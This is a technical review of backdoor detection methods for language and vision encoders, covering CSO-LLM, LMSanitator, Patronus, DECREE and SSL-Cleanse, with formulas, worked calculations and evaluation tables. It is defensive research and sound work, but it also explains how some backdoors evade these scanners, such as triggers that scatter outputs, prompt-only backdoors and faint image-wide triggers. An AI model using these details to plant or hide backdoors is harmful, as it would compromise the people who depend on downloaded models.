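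In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. In the five text rounds from March 2021 to January 2022, the Purdue team's scanners had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94, and those of a team from Indiana University ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. The report's results for inversion cover 17 rounds and include several perfect scores, but not all of these involved reconstructing a trigger. For reinforcement-learning agents, for instance, the successful scanner measured how sensitive the agent's decisions were to small changes in its observations. The text rounds are therefore a better guide to how well inversion works on language models.

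Inversion is also slow. In a round on object detection, where a scanner must consider many combinations of objects and classes, existing methods such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the time limit was ten minutes. Reese and colleagues add that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly if the trigger resembles ordinary data or several triggers lead to the same label.

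### Excluding words that belong to the class

Trigger inversion searches for anything that lowers the loss, and in a sentiment classifier, a word like "magnificent" lowers it even without a backdoor. Such words can cause false alarms in clean models and hide the real trigger in backdoored ones. An attacker has little reason to use them, since "magnificent" would look odd in a negative review. A scanner could exclude a list of such words, but it is hard to know how many to include.

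In *CSO-LLM*, for example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in FLAN-T5-small, a small text-generating model used as a sentiment classifier. Given the word "seriously" alone, the model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 98%. Banning every word that the model scores as strongly positive would have removed part of the trigger.

The same group had proposed a partial solution a year earlier in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Their method searches through real tokens instead of mixtures. It scores every token, keeps the best 20, tries adding every other token to each of these in every order, and again keeps the best 20. Candidates lose points if their internal activations resemble those of ordinary texts from the target class. In all five backdoored models they tested, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens.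 The full phrase came first or second in the two models for which they list three-token results. But the method still needed a list of about 3,000 banned tokens for each class.

CSO-LLM does without the list. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalisation, which means favouring candidates whose effect inside the model is unrelated to the normal features of the target class. The scanner looks for the candidate z with the lowest value of

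J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M(z) measures whether the candidate changes the label. It is the probability of a text's true class minus that of the target class, averaged over texts from the other classes. It is close to +1 if the candidate does nothing and close to −1 if it flips every text with high confidence. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty C(z) and is unrelated to the temperature in DBS.

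The penalty C(z) compares two changes in the model's internal activations φ, taken from one chosen layer. Adding z to a text x changes them by φ(x with z) − φ(x), and replacing x with an ordinary text x′ of the target class changes them by φ(x′) − φ(x). C(z) is the average cosine similarity between these changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review moves its activations towards those of genuine positive reviews, so the word has a high penalty. A backdoor trigger also changes the label, but it moves the activations in a different direction, so its penalty is low.

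Adding the penalty changes the ranking a lot. Judged by M alone, the best single token in the backdoored FLAN-T5-small was "Effective", with 0.241, and the trigger word, "seriously", came 830th, with 0.798. Their penalties were 0.327 and 0.100. With λ = 50, the totals are 0.241 + 16.35 ≈ 16.6 for "Effective" and 0.798 + 5.0 ≈ 5.8 for "seriously", so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" drops to 2,354th.

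Li and colleagues built two scanners on this score. One searches real tokens and can recover the trigger. The other optimises embeddings directly, which is faster but can only detect a backdoor, not recover its trigger. They tested both on FLAN-T5-small models trained on film reviews, 80 of them backdoored and 10 clean, and counted a detection only if the scanner also identified the right target class.

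| Scanner | Backdoored models detected (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, real tokens | 77 | 0 | 1,400 |
| CSO, embeddings | 71 | 1 | 20 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 60 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 8 |

The scan times are for a different model, Qwen3-0.6B, on one A100 graphics card. A scan with real tokens took over 23 hours, so it would be sensible to run the faster version first and search for the trigger only in models that it flags. The faster version raised few false alarms, even though unrestricted optimisation of embeddings had failed in the DBS experiments. The penalty seems to rule out most of the meaningless solutions.

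CSO was also much better at recovering the actual trigger. The trigger "Tell me seriously" has three tokens, so 20 backdoored versions of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, contained 60 trigger tokens in total. CSO found 55 of them, PICCOLO found three and DBS found one. A scanner can detect a backdoor using any string that has the same effect as the trigger, but the real phrase is more useful afterwards, for instance for searching incoming messages or training data.

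To choose the layer and λ without reference models, Li and colleagues plant their own backdoor in copies of the suspect model and pick the settings that detect it best. The method's main weakness comes from the penalty. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", both versions missed all ten backdoored models, though an input filter that looks for out-of-place words caught the phrase easily. All the models tested were text generators used as classifiers, so the results may not carry over to BERT and RoBERTa.

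### Why the search stalls on task-agnostic backdoors

None of these methods can scan a bare encoder directly, because the loss L(t, y) requires a target label y and an encoder outputs only vectors. Shen and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the suspect encoder and then scanning the classifier with DBS. The classifier supplies labels, but the attacker did not choose them, so several triggers may lead to the same label and some labels may have no trigger.

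A second difficulty is that gradient descent finds the true trigger only if it starts somewhere the loss slopes down towards it. Wei and colleagues plotted PICCOLO's loss around the correct trigger for two kinds of backdoor. With an ordinary backdoor aimed at one label, the region of low loss around the trigger was wide. With the task-agnostic POR attack, it was small and surrounded by peaks, so a nearly correct candidate gives the search hardly any indication that it is close. Wei and colleagues think that the layers PICCOLO adds in front of the model make the problem worse, because deeper networks are harder to optimise through.

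PICCOLO found no true triggers in news classifiers built on POR-backdoored encoders of twelve architectures. In the few runs where its loss became low, it had found adversarial words that change the label without using the backdoor.

Wei and colleagues did not test DBS. They argue that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it rejects false solutions, which does not help if the search never reaches the true one. This argument is not entirely convincing, because DBS starts at a high temperature to smooth the loss landscape and widen the hollow around the true solution. DBS might do better than PICCOLO on POR, but it would still need a head and a list of labels. LMSanitator searches for the planted vector instead of the trigger, and that vector is present in the encoder's output before anyone attaches a head.

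## How LMSanitator finds a backdoor by searching for abnormal outputs

LMSanitator inserts a few adjustable vectors into ordinary sentences and changes them until the encoder's output becomes abnormal. It doesn't try to turn these vectors into a word. A task-agnostic backdoor makes the encoder output a planted vector when triggered, so any input that sets off the backdoor will reveal that vector, even if a person couldn't type the input. Wei and colleagues describe this as shifting the aim of inversion from the input to the output.

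The shift makes the search easier. The scanner can adjust embeddings directly, because the result doesn't have to match a row of the embedding table, and it doesn't need PICCOLO's extra layers. When Wei and colleagues plotted LMSanitator's loss around a correct trigger, the region of low loss was wider than PICCOLO's.

The DBS experiments showed that embeddings that match no word can make even a clean model behave strangely. LMSanitator therefore needs a definition of "abnormal" that includes a planted vector but excludes the strange outputs that any encoder gives for unusual inputs.

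### What an abnormal output looks like

Wei and colleagues based their definition on two observations. They planted a POR backdoor in BERT-base, took one sentence from the film review dataset SST-2, and inserted different words into it. With 200 random words, the CLS outputs stayed close together. With a trigger word, the output moved far away from the rest. For a text x, ordinary words w₁ and w₂, and a trigger t,

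distance(x ⊕ w₁, x ⊕ t) ≫ distance(x ⊕ w₁, x ⊕ w₂)

where the distance is between the encoder's outputs for the two texts.

They then took 200 different sentences and compared the outputs with and without the same trigger. The outputs for the original sentences were scattered, but with the trigger they all landed on practically the same point:

distance(x₁ ⊕ t, x₂ ⊕ t) ≪ distance(x₁, x₂)

Both results occur because the attacker wants a fixed output. *Patronus*, which describes a later scanner, reports the same pattern in cosine similarities for BERT.

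| Outputs compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| A text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Two texts with the same trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Two ordinary texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The trigger hardly changes anything in the clean model, where it is just another word, but in the backdoored model it almost completely replaces the meaning of the text.

A scanner has to check both that an insertion shifts the encoder's outputs a long way and that it makes them alike. Wei and colleagues saw unusual insertions cause large shifts in clean encoders without making the outputs alike.

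### How the search works

LMSanitator first copies the suspect encoder and freezes the weights of both versions. It then runs each sentence through both, inserting seven trainable vectors at a random position among the sentence's embeddings in one version. The other version processes the sentence unchanged to produce the reference output. LMSanitator doesn't need a trusted encoder for this, because the backdoor is inactive in the reference as long as the sentences don't contain the trigger.

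Wei and colleagues chose seven vectors because most words consist of one to three tokens, and they consider seven enough for triggers of up to three words. For longer triggers, they cite earlier research in which a small part of a trigger sentence was often enough to activate the backdoor.

Three losses guide the search. Write F for the output with the inserted vectors and R for the reference output. The distance loss is

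L_D = −average of MSE(F, R)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. Suppose an encoder with four outputs gives R = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0) for a sentence, and the insertion changes this to the planted vector (1, 1, −1, −1). The squared differences are 0.64, 1.21, 1.69 and 1, so the MSE is about 1.14 and the distance loss is −1.14. If the insertion had no effect, the loss would be 0. Minimising the loss stops the search from settling on vectors that behave like ordinary words.

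The diversity loss measures whether different sentences end up with the same output:

L_div = −average entropy of each output number across the batch

For each position in the output vector, the scanner compares the values from all the sentences in a batch, which is the group it processes together. It converts these values into shares that add up to one and calculates their Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. High entropy therefore means that the sentences have nearly identical outputs. Without the entropy loss, the search could settle on an insertion that gives each sentence a different unusual output.

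Wei and colleagues do not specify how they convert the values, some of which are negative, into shares, but a softmax over the batch is the natural choice. With a softmax, four sentences whose first output numbers are all 1 get shares of 25% each, and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If the numbers are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the shares are 44%, 6%, 44% and 6%, and the entropy falls to 1.06.

The path loss matters once the search has found something. An attacker usually plants several vectors, and a search that keeps returning to the easiest one would miss the others. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the candidates found so far, the path loss is

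L_P = −maxᵢ MSE(F, cᵢ)

and it is zero while the list is empty. The scanner minimises the weighted sum L = L_D + L_div + 0.5 L_P, changing only the seven inserted vectors. One run of the search goes as follows:

1. Copy seven neighbouring rows of the embedding table into the trainable vectors. The starting row is 70 times the seed, a counter that begins at zero.
2. Feed the clean sentences through both versions of the encoder in batches of 32, and adjust the vectors to reduce the loss.
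3. When any gradient exceeds 0.005, cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its initial value.
4. After two passes through the sentences, give up if the outputs haven't moved far enough. Otherwise continue for two more passes.
5. If the run succeeds, save the output and the inserted vectors as a candidate. Then increase the seed by one and start again.

The limit in the fourth step applies only to the distance loss, because Wei and colleagues noticed that outputs move away from the reference first and become alike later. By default, the distance loss must fall below −0.1, so the MSE must exceed 0.1. A vector of ones and minus ones, as in their POR attacks, would easily meet this limit because its MSE from an unrelated output would be at least about 1.

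The learning rate has to change because the loss is almost flat in most places. The gradients there are tiny, and only large steps make progress. The gradients grow close to a planted vector, where steps of the same size would jump over it.

Even so, in experiments on RoBERTa-large with a single planted vector, the search succeeded on average only once in 20 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would find the vector 64% of the time, and 30 would find it 79% of the time. Wei and colleagues call the repeated restarts fuzz training, after fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program many random inputs to see which ones make it crash.

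### Rejecting false candidates

A candidate has to pass two filters. The range filter compares the inserted vectors with the encoder's embedding table. If any number in them falls outside the table's range of values, LMSanitator discards the candidate, because the strange output may be due to an extreme input. A vector can stay within the range on all 768 numbers and still be far from every real word, so the filter removes only the most obviously artificial inputs.

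The diversity filter rejects candidates whose outputs moved far from the reference but remained different from one another. By default, the diversity loss must be −3.446 or lower. With a batch size of 32, the entropy of the 32 shares cannot exceed ln 32, or about 3.466, which it reaches when all the shares are equal. A candidate's entropy must come within 0.02 of that maximum.

If the scanner uses a softmax, the outputs must be alike to within a standard deviation of about 0.2. The entropy of values with a small standard deviation σ is roughly ln 32 − σ²/2, so a shortfall of 0.02 corresponds to a σ of about 0.2. For a planted vector of ones and minus ones, the values at a typical position may therefore vary by about a fifth of their size. The limit applies to absolute differences, so it is stricter for an encoder with larger outputs.

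The threshold has to change with the batch size. With 64 sentences, the maximum entropy is 4.159, and the default threshold would accept outputs that differ widely. To keep the same margin, the threshold should be about −4.139. With 16 sentences, the maximum is 2.773, so no candidate could reach the default threshold and LMSanitator would pass every model as clean. Wei and colleagues warn users to lower the threshold for larger batches, but keeping the default for a smaller batch is more dangerous because users would see no sign of a problem.

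After a set number of restarts, the scanner flags the encoder if at least one candidate has survived both filters. More restarts therefore give the scanner more chances to find a real backdoor, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

### How often it detects a backdoor

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 960 models, half of them clean, from two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa. They gave each backdoored model six triggers, chosen at random from a list of 200 words and two-word phrases, and kept only models in which the backdoor had trained successfully. With 30 restarts per model, LMSanitator classified 92.8% correctly, missing 8.3% of the backdoored models and flagging 6.0% of the clean ones.

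| Output scanned | Attacks | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | POR and NeuBA | 20 of 240 | 24 of 240 |
| MASK | BToP | 1 of 120 | 4 of 120 |
| Ordinary tokens | POR variant | 19 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| All | | 40 of 480 | 29 of 480 |

NeuBA accounts for 18 of the 20 missed backdoors in the CLS row. The averages also don't show the large differences between the four architectures, which are covered in a later section.

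In these tests, the scanner checked the output that the attacker had corrupted. A real user would not know which of the three outputs to check and might have to scan them all, which would give each clean encoder three chances to trigger a false alarm. If the errors were independent, about 14% of clean encoders would fail at least one scan, more than twice the pooled rate.

Wei and colleagues made the clean models by fine-tuning the original encoders on six classification tasks, with 20 random seeds for each task. For each attack, they drew a new random sample of 30 clean models per architecture, so the same model could appear in several samples. The false-alarm rate may be different for the encoders people usually download, which are general-purpose and not yet fine-tuned.

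A detection scan of BERT-base took seven minutes on a consumer graphics card, about a minute longer than PICCOLO took. XLNet-large, the slowest of twelve architectures, took 44 minutes.

### Finding every planted vector

Finding one planted vector is enough to detect a backdoor. But a user who keeps a flagged encoder and monitors it for triggers needs to find as many as possible, because the monitor compares new outputs with the vectors already found. Wei and colleagues therefore increased the number of restarts to 1,000. They tested this on 42 backdoored models from twelve architectures, including DeBERTa, ALBERT, ERNIE and XLNet, and found 239 of the 252 planted vectors (94.8%).

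A thousand restarts took three and a half hours for BERT-base and just over 24 hours for XLNet-large. A search that stopped sooner, after 200 consecutive restarts without a new vector, still found 228 of the 252.

LMSanitator also did well on two models its developers had not made. Zhang and colleagues had published a BERT and a RoBERTa encoder with NeuBA backdoors on Hugging Face, each with six planted vectors. The scanner found all six in RoBERTa and five in BERT. The triggers in the BERT model were mathematical symbols such as ≈ and ∈, which would not appear on most lists of suspicious words. Both models were research demonstrations of an attack Wei and colleagues had already studied, so what they call a real-world case study is only a modest test of how well the scanner handles new attacks.

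The searches also found vectors that nobody had planted. Wei and colleagues traced one to a combination of two triggers. When they inserted "qt" and "pt" into the same text, the encoder's output closely resembled the unexplained vector, which looked like the two planted vectors superimposed. The seven vectors inserted during the search can activate two short triggers at once. *Patronus* describes the same effect in a search for words. Only about 53% of the words it flagged in backdoored models were triggers the attacker had chosen, and the others produced outputs similar to those of several triggers combined.

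These extra vectors are by-products of a backdoor, so they don't make the verdict wrong. But a user can't infer the number of planted triggers from the number of vectors a search returns.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wei and colleagues tested the path loss and the change in learning rate by removing each in turn and counting the restarts needed to find three different vectors. They used 30 BERT-base and 30 RoBERTa-base models with POR backdoors.

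Without the path loss, the search kept returning to vectors it had already found. On BERT-base, it had found only two different vectors after 1,000 restarts, while the full method needed 53. Too much weight on this loss makes the search less likely to succeed, so LMSanitator recommends a weight between 0.25 and 0.5.

This improvement is somewhat surprising, because the published formula doesn't quite work as intended. It uses the largest distance to a known candidate, so it pushes the output away from the farthest one. Suppose the search has found two opposite vectors of ones and minus ones, whose MSE is 4. A new vector that differs from each of them in half its positions has an MSE of 2 from both. Returning to a known vector would give a path loss of −4 and finding the new one would give −2, so minimizing the loss would favor the known vector. With the smallest distance, the losses would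 be 0 and −2, which would favor the new one. The maximum may be a mistake, although Wei and colleagues also specify it in their written explanation. It would be worth trying both when reimplementing the method.

Removing the change in learning rate had no visible effect on the results for BERT-base, but LMSanitator then found hardly any of the planted vectors in RoBERTa-base. A scanner without this change would probably report many backdoored RoBERTa models as clean.

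Wei and colleagues also varied the relative weights of the distance and diversity losses. With equal weights, LMSanitator missed the fewest backdoors on all four architectures. Other weights produced fewer false alarms on some architectures, but the rate with equal weights was still fairly low. They kept both filters on during these experiments, so it is unclear how many false alarms each one prevents.

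With only 20 restarts, LMSanitator found at least one planted vector in each of the twelve POR-backdoored encoders on which PICCOLO had failed. It recovered 33 of the 72 vectors in total, which shows that detecting a backdoor takes much less work than recovering all of its vectors.

### What the scanner needs

LMSanitator needs the encoder's weights, so it can scan a downloaded encoder but not one that a company offers only through an online interface. It also needs clean text, which is easy to find. Wei and colleagues took 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, excluding any that were in the attacker's training data.

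Choosing the settings is harder, because a new architecture may need its own shadow models. For example, the initial learning rate for RoBERTa was ten times that for BERT. Wei and colleagues used only shadow models with BToP backdoors, which may have helped LMSanitator a little with BToP, the attack it missed least often. But it missed only two of the 120 models with POR backdoors, so the settings carry over to at least one other attack.

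### Natural backdoors and the choice of reference

A clean encoder can have the same two properties as a backdoored one. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) introduces AMDET, a scanner for the text encoders in CLIP models that also searches the embedding layer for an input with an abnormal effect. The paper describes "natural backdoor features" in clean models. When the input contained one of these features, the model ignored the rest of the text, and an image generator using that model produced identical pictures for different descriptions.

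An input like this would pass LMSanitator's diversity filter, and it might pass the range filter too. The reference output would not help distinguish a planted response from one that arose in ordinary training, because it comes from a copy of the same encoder. AMDET instead compares the suspect encoder with an "anchor", either the official CLIP model or an earlier version from the same family, that the user assumes to be clean. A planted backdoor should produce a large difference between the two models, while a natural feature may appear in both.

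A trusted anchor should therefore reduce false alarms, but one is not always available. LMSanitator instead uses a copy of the encoder itself, which is more practical when the encoder's origin is unknown, but it treats any behaviour that sufficiently resembles a backdoor as a backdoor.

### Searching for words with the same two observations

*Patronus* uses the observations behind LMSanitator to search for actual triggers, and adds a third, that different triggers in the same encoder produce clearly different outputs. Its scanner searches for eight candidate words at once, starting with random words and repeatedly replacing them, using gradients to estimate which replacement would improve the result most. It accepts a word as a trigger if adding it changes the output drastically (a cosine similarity below 0.4) and gives different texts almost the same output (a similarity above 0.9).

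LMSanitator detected 435 of 436 models with POR or NeuBA backdoors and flagged none of 15 clean models. The detection rate is impressive, but the false-alarm result is less informative because a scanner that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would still have a 9% chance of flagging none of 15.

*Patronus* also reports finding more triggers than LMSanitator, but it tested a rebuilt version of LMSanitator that searches for words. In 100 rounds of searching, that version found 90% to 93% of single-token triggers and 61% to 76% of whole-word triggers. The new scanner found 99% to 100% and 77% to 86%, respectively, in five rounds. The comparison is not a fair test of the original LMSanitator, because the rebuilt version drops its main idea, which is to search directly over embeddings.

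A more important criticism in *Patronus* is that fine-tuning changes an encoder's outputs, so planted vectors found beforehand may no longer match those of the finished model, although the trigger words stay the same. This is a good reason not to rely on a list of vectors to monitor a fully fine-tuned model. The criticism doesn't apply to scanning the encoder before adaptation, and it matters much less for prompt-tuning.

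### Backdoors it cannot find

LMSanitator relies on a trigger sending every text to nearly the same output. A backdoor that moves each text's output far while preserving the differences between outputs would satisfy the distance loss but fail the diversity filter, so the scanner would discard the evidence. Attackers who know about the filter can scatter the outputs, though in Wei and colleagues' tests this also weakened the attack.

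An attacker who knows the victim's task has less need for a fixed vector. To get spam past a particular filter, the trigger only has to move each message across the boundary between "spam" and "legitimate", and the messages can end up anywhere on the other side. LMSanitator might detect such a backdoor if the outputs happened to bunch together, but the attack doesn't require this. PICCOLO and DBS, which search for a change of label, are better suited to this case.

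LMSanitator cannot find a backdoor that exists only in a trained prompt. It examines the encoder with its own seven vectors inserted and does not use the prompt that the contractor delivered, so if the encoder is clean, there is no planted vector to find. Wei and colleagues mention two attacks of this kind, PPT and BadPrompt, and exclude them from their study. Adding the delivered prompt to both copies of the encoder would not be enough, because both attacks aim at a chosen label in a known task and might not produce a fixed output. A scanner for these backdoors has to examine the encoder and the prompt together and look for a change in the classifier's decision.

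## Scanning vision encoders that have no labels

Many image encoders learn from unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, a widely used approach, the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image and different embeddings to different images. The finished encoder has no classes, so a scanner can't look for the label that a trigger forces. This rules out Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger one class at a time.

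As with text encoders, a defender could train a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose backdoor made it represent any triggered image like a photograph of the digit 1. They trained three classifiers on it and scanned each with Neural Cleanse, which flags a model whose anomaly index exceeds 2. The index was 2.18 for a classifier of digits, but only 1.23 for everyday objects and 1.49 for traffic signs. The scan worked only when the classifier had a class for the attacker's target, which a defender would have to guess. Each classifier also took 15 to 60 minutes to train.

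### Searching for a small patch that makes images alike

Feng and colleagues introduced DECREE, which scans the encoder itself. They first measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random photographs. In a clean encoder, the similarity averaged 0.22, and adding a trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. The attack ties the trigger to one target embedding, such as a truck's, much as POR ties a trigger word to a planted vector.

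Similar embeddings aren't enough to prove a backdoor, however. If a scanner covered every photograph completely with the same picture, any encoder would give them all the same embedding. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest edit that has this effect. The edit consists of a pattern t, which holds the new colours, and a mask a, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It turns an image x into

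x′ = (1 − a) × x + a × t

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and 0.5 mixes the old and new colours equally. If f is the encoder and S is the average cosine similarity between f(x′) for all pairs of images in a batch, the scanner has to

minimise the sum of a over all pixels, subject to S > 0.99

In DECREE's published formula, the mask m gives the share of each pixel to keep, but the formula minimises m, which would replace as much of the image as possible. *Poison-then-Hide*, which includes a 2026 reproduction of DECREE, fixes this by measuring the edited share, a = 1 − m.

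A scan has four steps:

1. Start with a random mask and pattern, and apply them to a batch of ordinary images.
2. Compute the embeddings and their average similarity.
3. Use gradients to adjust the mask and pattern, making the embeddings more alike and the mask smaller.
4. When the search ends, divide the sum of the mask by the number of pixels. Flag the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

The reproduction runs 400 rounds of adjustment and replaces the strict condition on S with a penalty. It minimises the mask's normalised size plus ten times any shortfall in S below 0.99, along with a small term that discourages speckled masks. A similarity of 0.95 therefore adds 0.4, as much as replacing 40% of the image. Anyone using this version should check the final similarity, because the search may end slightly below 0.99 if that allows a smaller mask.

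### Calculating the size of a mask

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 5,018 fully replaced pixels, or a square about 71 pixels wide. Suppose the search produces a mask that fully replaces a 24-by-24 patch and has a value of 0.02 everywhere else. The patch contributes 576 and the other 49,600 pixels contribute 992, for a total of 1,568. The normalised size is 1,568 / 50,176, or about 0.03, which is below the threshold, so DECREE flags the encoder. If the mask instead averaged 0.3 across the whole image, its normalised size would be 0.3 and DECREE would not flag the encoder.

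Feng and colleagues divide the mask's sum by the number of colour values, which is three per pixel, so the sum must also count each pixel three times. Counting each pixel once would make every result a third of its correct value. A clean encoder with a true size of 0.24 would then score 0.08 and look backdoored.

### The same collapse as in LMSanitator

The second observation behind LMSanitator was that a trigger makes an encoder produce almost the same output for different sentences. DECREE looks for the same collapse in image encoders. LMSanitator always inserts seven vectors and leaves the words of the sentence in place, so a collapse is enough to raise suspicion. DECREE can overwrite the whole image, which would cause a collapse in any encoder, so it flags an encoder only when a small overwrite is enough.

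DECREE doesn't need an equivalent of LMSanitator's range filter, because an attacker can put any colour in a pixel. It also runs only one search per encoder.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, all of them ResNets, including the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The target was an image in most of the attacks and a set of captions containing a chosen word, such as "a photo of a truck", in the others. The main experiments used a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger.

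| Pretraining data | Encoder | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders missed | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Image | 0 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | Image | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Image | 0 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Image | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet-50 | Image | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
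| CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet-50 | Captions | 3 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

Using the same threshold for all 444 encoders, DECREE classified 439 correctly (98.9%), with an AUROC of 0.998. The three backdoored encoders it missed had all been attacked using captions that contained the word "one". Feng and colleagues explain that an attack on captions has many slightly different targets, so the triggered embeddings are less concentrated. A slightly higher threshold would have caught these encoders.

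Scans of encoders trained on CIFAR-10 took 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse took five to ten minutes, not counting the time to train the classifier it needs.

These results apply to strong backdoors. For attacks aimed at an image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. A weaker backdoor may not make the embeddings of different images as similar, and DECREE would then need a larger mask.

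They also varied the trigger. A white square covering 9.8% of the image gave a mask size of 0.037, and one covering 19.1% gave only 0.049, probably because the encoder had learned just part of the square. Colour mattered more, with green and purple squares giving sizes of 0.082 and 0.081, close to the threshold.

DECREE needs ordinary images for its search, but a defender may not have the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 using photographs from STL-10, and the mask sizes still clearly separated clean and backdoored encoders. They also used substitute images for the CLIP scans, since CLIP's training data are not public. *BackdoorIDS* lists DECREE among the defences that depend on training data, but these results suggest that the dependence is weak. However, STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are similar sets of everyday objects, so the test is weaker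 evidence about scanning a medical encoder with everyday photographs. The number of images hardly mattered. In one comparison, the mask size was 0.034 with 50 images and 0.037 with 1,000.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

DECREE's threshold relies on the assumption that a small, localised edit can activate the backdoor. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption on three newer attacks. DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a mask size of about 0.08. It missed CTRL because the trigger is spread over the whole image, and it missed SSL-Backdoor because the attack, although it uses a patch, worked less than 10% of the time. Both missed attacks had mask sizes of about 0.23.

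Feng and colleagues also tried two image-wide triggers from research on ordinary classifiers, one of which slightly warps the picture. Both succeeded about 10% of the time on a ten-class task, no better than chance. They concluded that such triggers hardly work on encoders that learn without labels.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that four existing inconspicuous triggers had average success rates of only 11% to 29%, but a faint trigger designed for self-supervised encoders reached 99.1%. DECREE missed all six encoders with the new backdoor because its mask sizes for them, between 0.15 and 0.39, were too large to be flagged.

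A faint trigger doesn't necessarily need a large mask, since a mask of 0.06 over the whole image has a size of only 0.06. The difficulty may be that DECREE mixes each pixel with a fixed colour, whereas a faint trigger can add a small amount to the existing colour or change with the picture. A warp, for example, moves pixels, which no single pattern of colours can do to every photograph. DECREE can therefore only approximate these triggers, and a close approximation may require a strong mask.

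*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) extended the comparison to two large vision transformers, CLIP ViT-L and EVA ViT-G. With a white square as the trigger, both encoders had mask sizes below 0.1, so DECREE also works on transformers. The EVA result is more convincing because the backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time on EVA but only about 2% of the time on CLIP. With a faint image-wide trigger, the attack succeeded almost every time on both encoders, but the mask sizes were 0.220 for CLIP and 0.498 for EVA, close to those of the clean encoders. This attack also trained the encoders to resist DECREE's search, so the faintness of the trigger may not be the only reason DECREE missed the backdoors. The reproduction that clarified the mask's sign also missed every dormant backdoor it tested, a case covered in the later discussion of attackers who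 know the scanner.

Raising the threshold to 0.4 would catch all six encoders with the 2024 backdoor, but it would also flag a clean CLIP ViT-L.

### Clean encoders that react like backdoored ones

Universal perturbations, which T-Miner has to filter out for text, also exist for images, and DECREE could mistake a small enough one for a trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* measured how far a faint universal perturbation could move the outputs of clean encoders towards a chosen image. The average cosine similarity to that image rose from 0.29 to 0.56 in CLIP ViT-L, but only from about 0.50 to 0.54 in EVA.

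These figures show that a clean encoder's outputs can move together. They measure similarity to a target, not between the altered images, so they don't show that the perturbation would pass DECREE's test. DECREE relies on clean encoders needing a much larger edit before their outputs become nearly identical, which was true of 109 of the 111 clean encoders in the original evaluation. A trusted encoder with the same architecture could serve as an anchor, as in AMDET. A result of 0.09 would be more worrying if the trusted encoder scored 0.5 than if it scored 0.11.

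### Using clusters in place of labels

Some backdoors don't give all triggered images the same embedding, even when the trigger is a patch. For example, if an outsider adds a trigger only to unlabelled images of one class, the encoder may link the trigger to that class instead. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) report in *SSL-Cleanse* that DECREE is about 50% accurate on such attacks. Their own scanner sorts unlabelled images into clusters so that it can run something like a class-by-class search.

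SSL-Cleanse first estimates how many clusters the embeddings form. It tries a range of cluster counts, scores how well each image fits its cluster, and averages neighbouring scores to reduce noise. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, it estimated 100 clusters with averaging, while an existing method estimated 20. The better estimate improved detection accuracy by 30 percentage points.

For each cluster, the scanner then searches for two edits that make images from other clusters resemble those in the chosen one. One search keeps the edited area small, which suits patches. The other keeps the total strength of the edit low, which suits faint triggers that cover the whole image. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small result suggests a backdoor. The scanner calculates the anomaly index

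M = |x − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

and flags the encoder if a small edit has an index above 2. Suppose the edits for five clusters have sizes of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the edit of size 20 has an index of 80 / 14.826, or about 5.4.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders, half of them backdoored, and classified 81.3% correctly. The scanner missed 150 of the backdoored encoders and flagged 74 of the clean ones. Accuracy was 84.2% for CTRL, the image-wide attack that DECREE had missed, and 78.5% for SSL-Backdoor. These error rates are much higher than DECREE's in 2023, but the backdoors were harder to find. Their average success rates ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the setting, whereas most of the backdoors in DECREE's evaluation worked at least 99% of the time.

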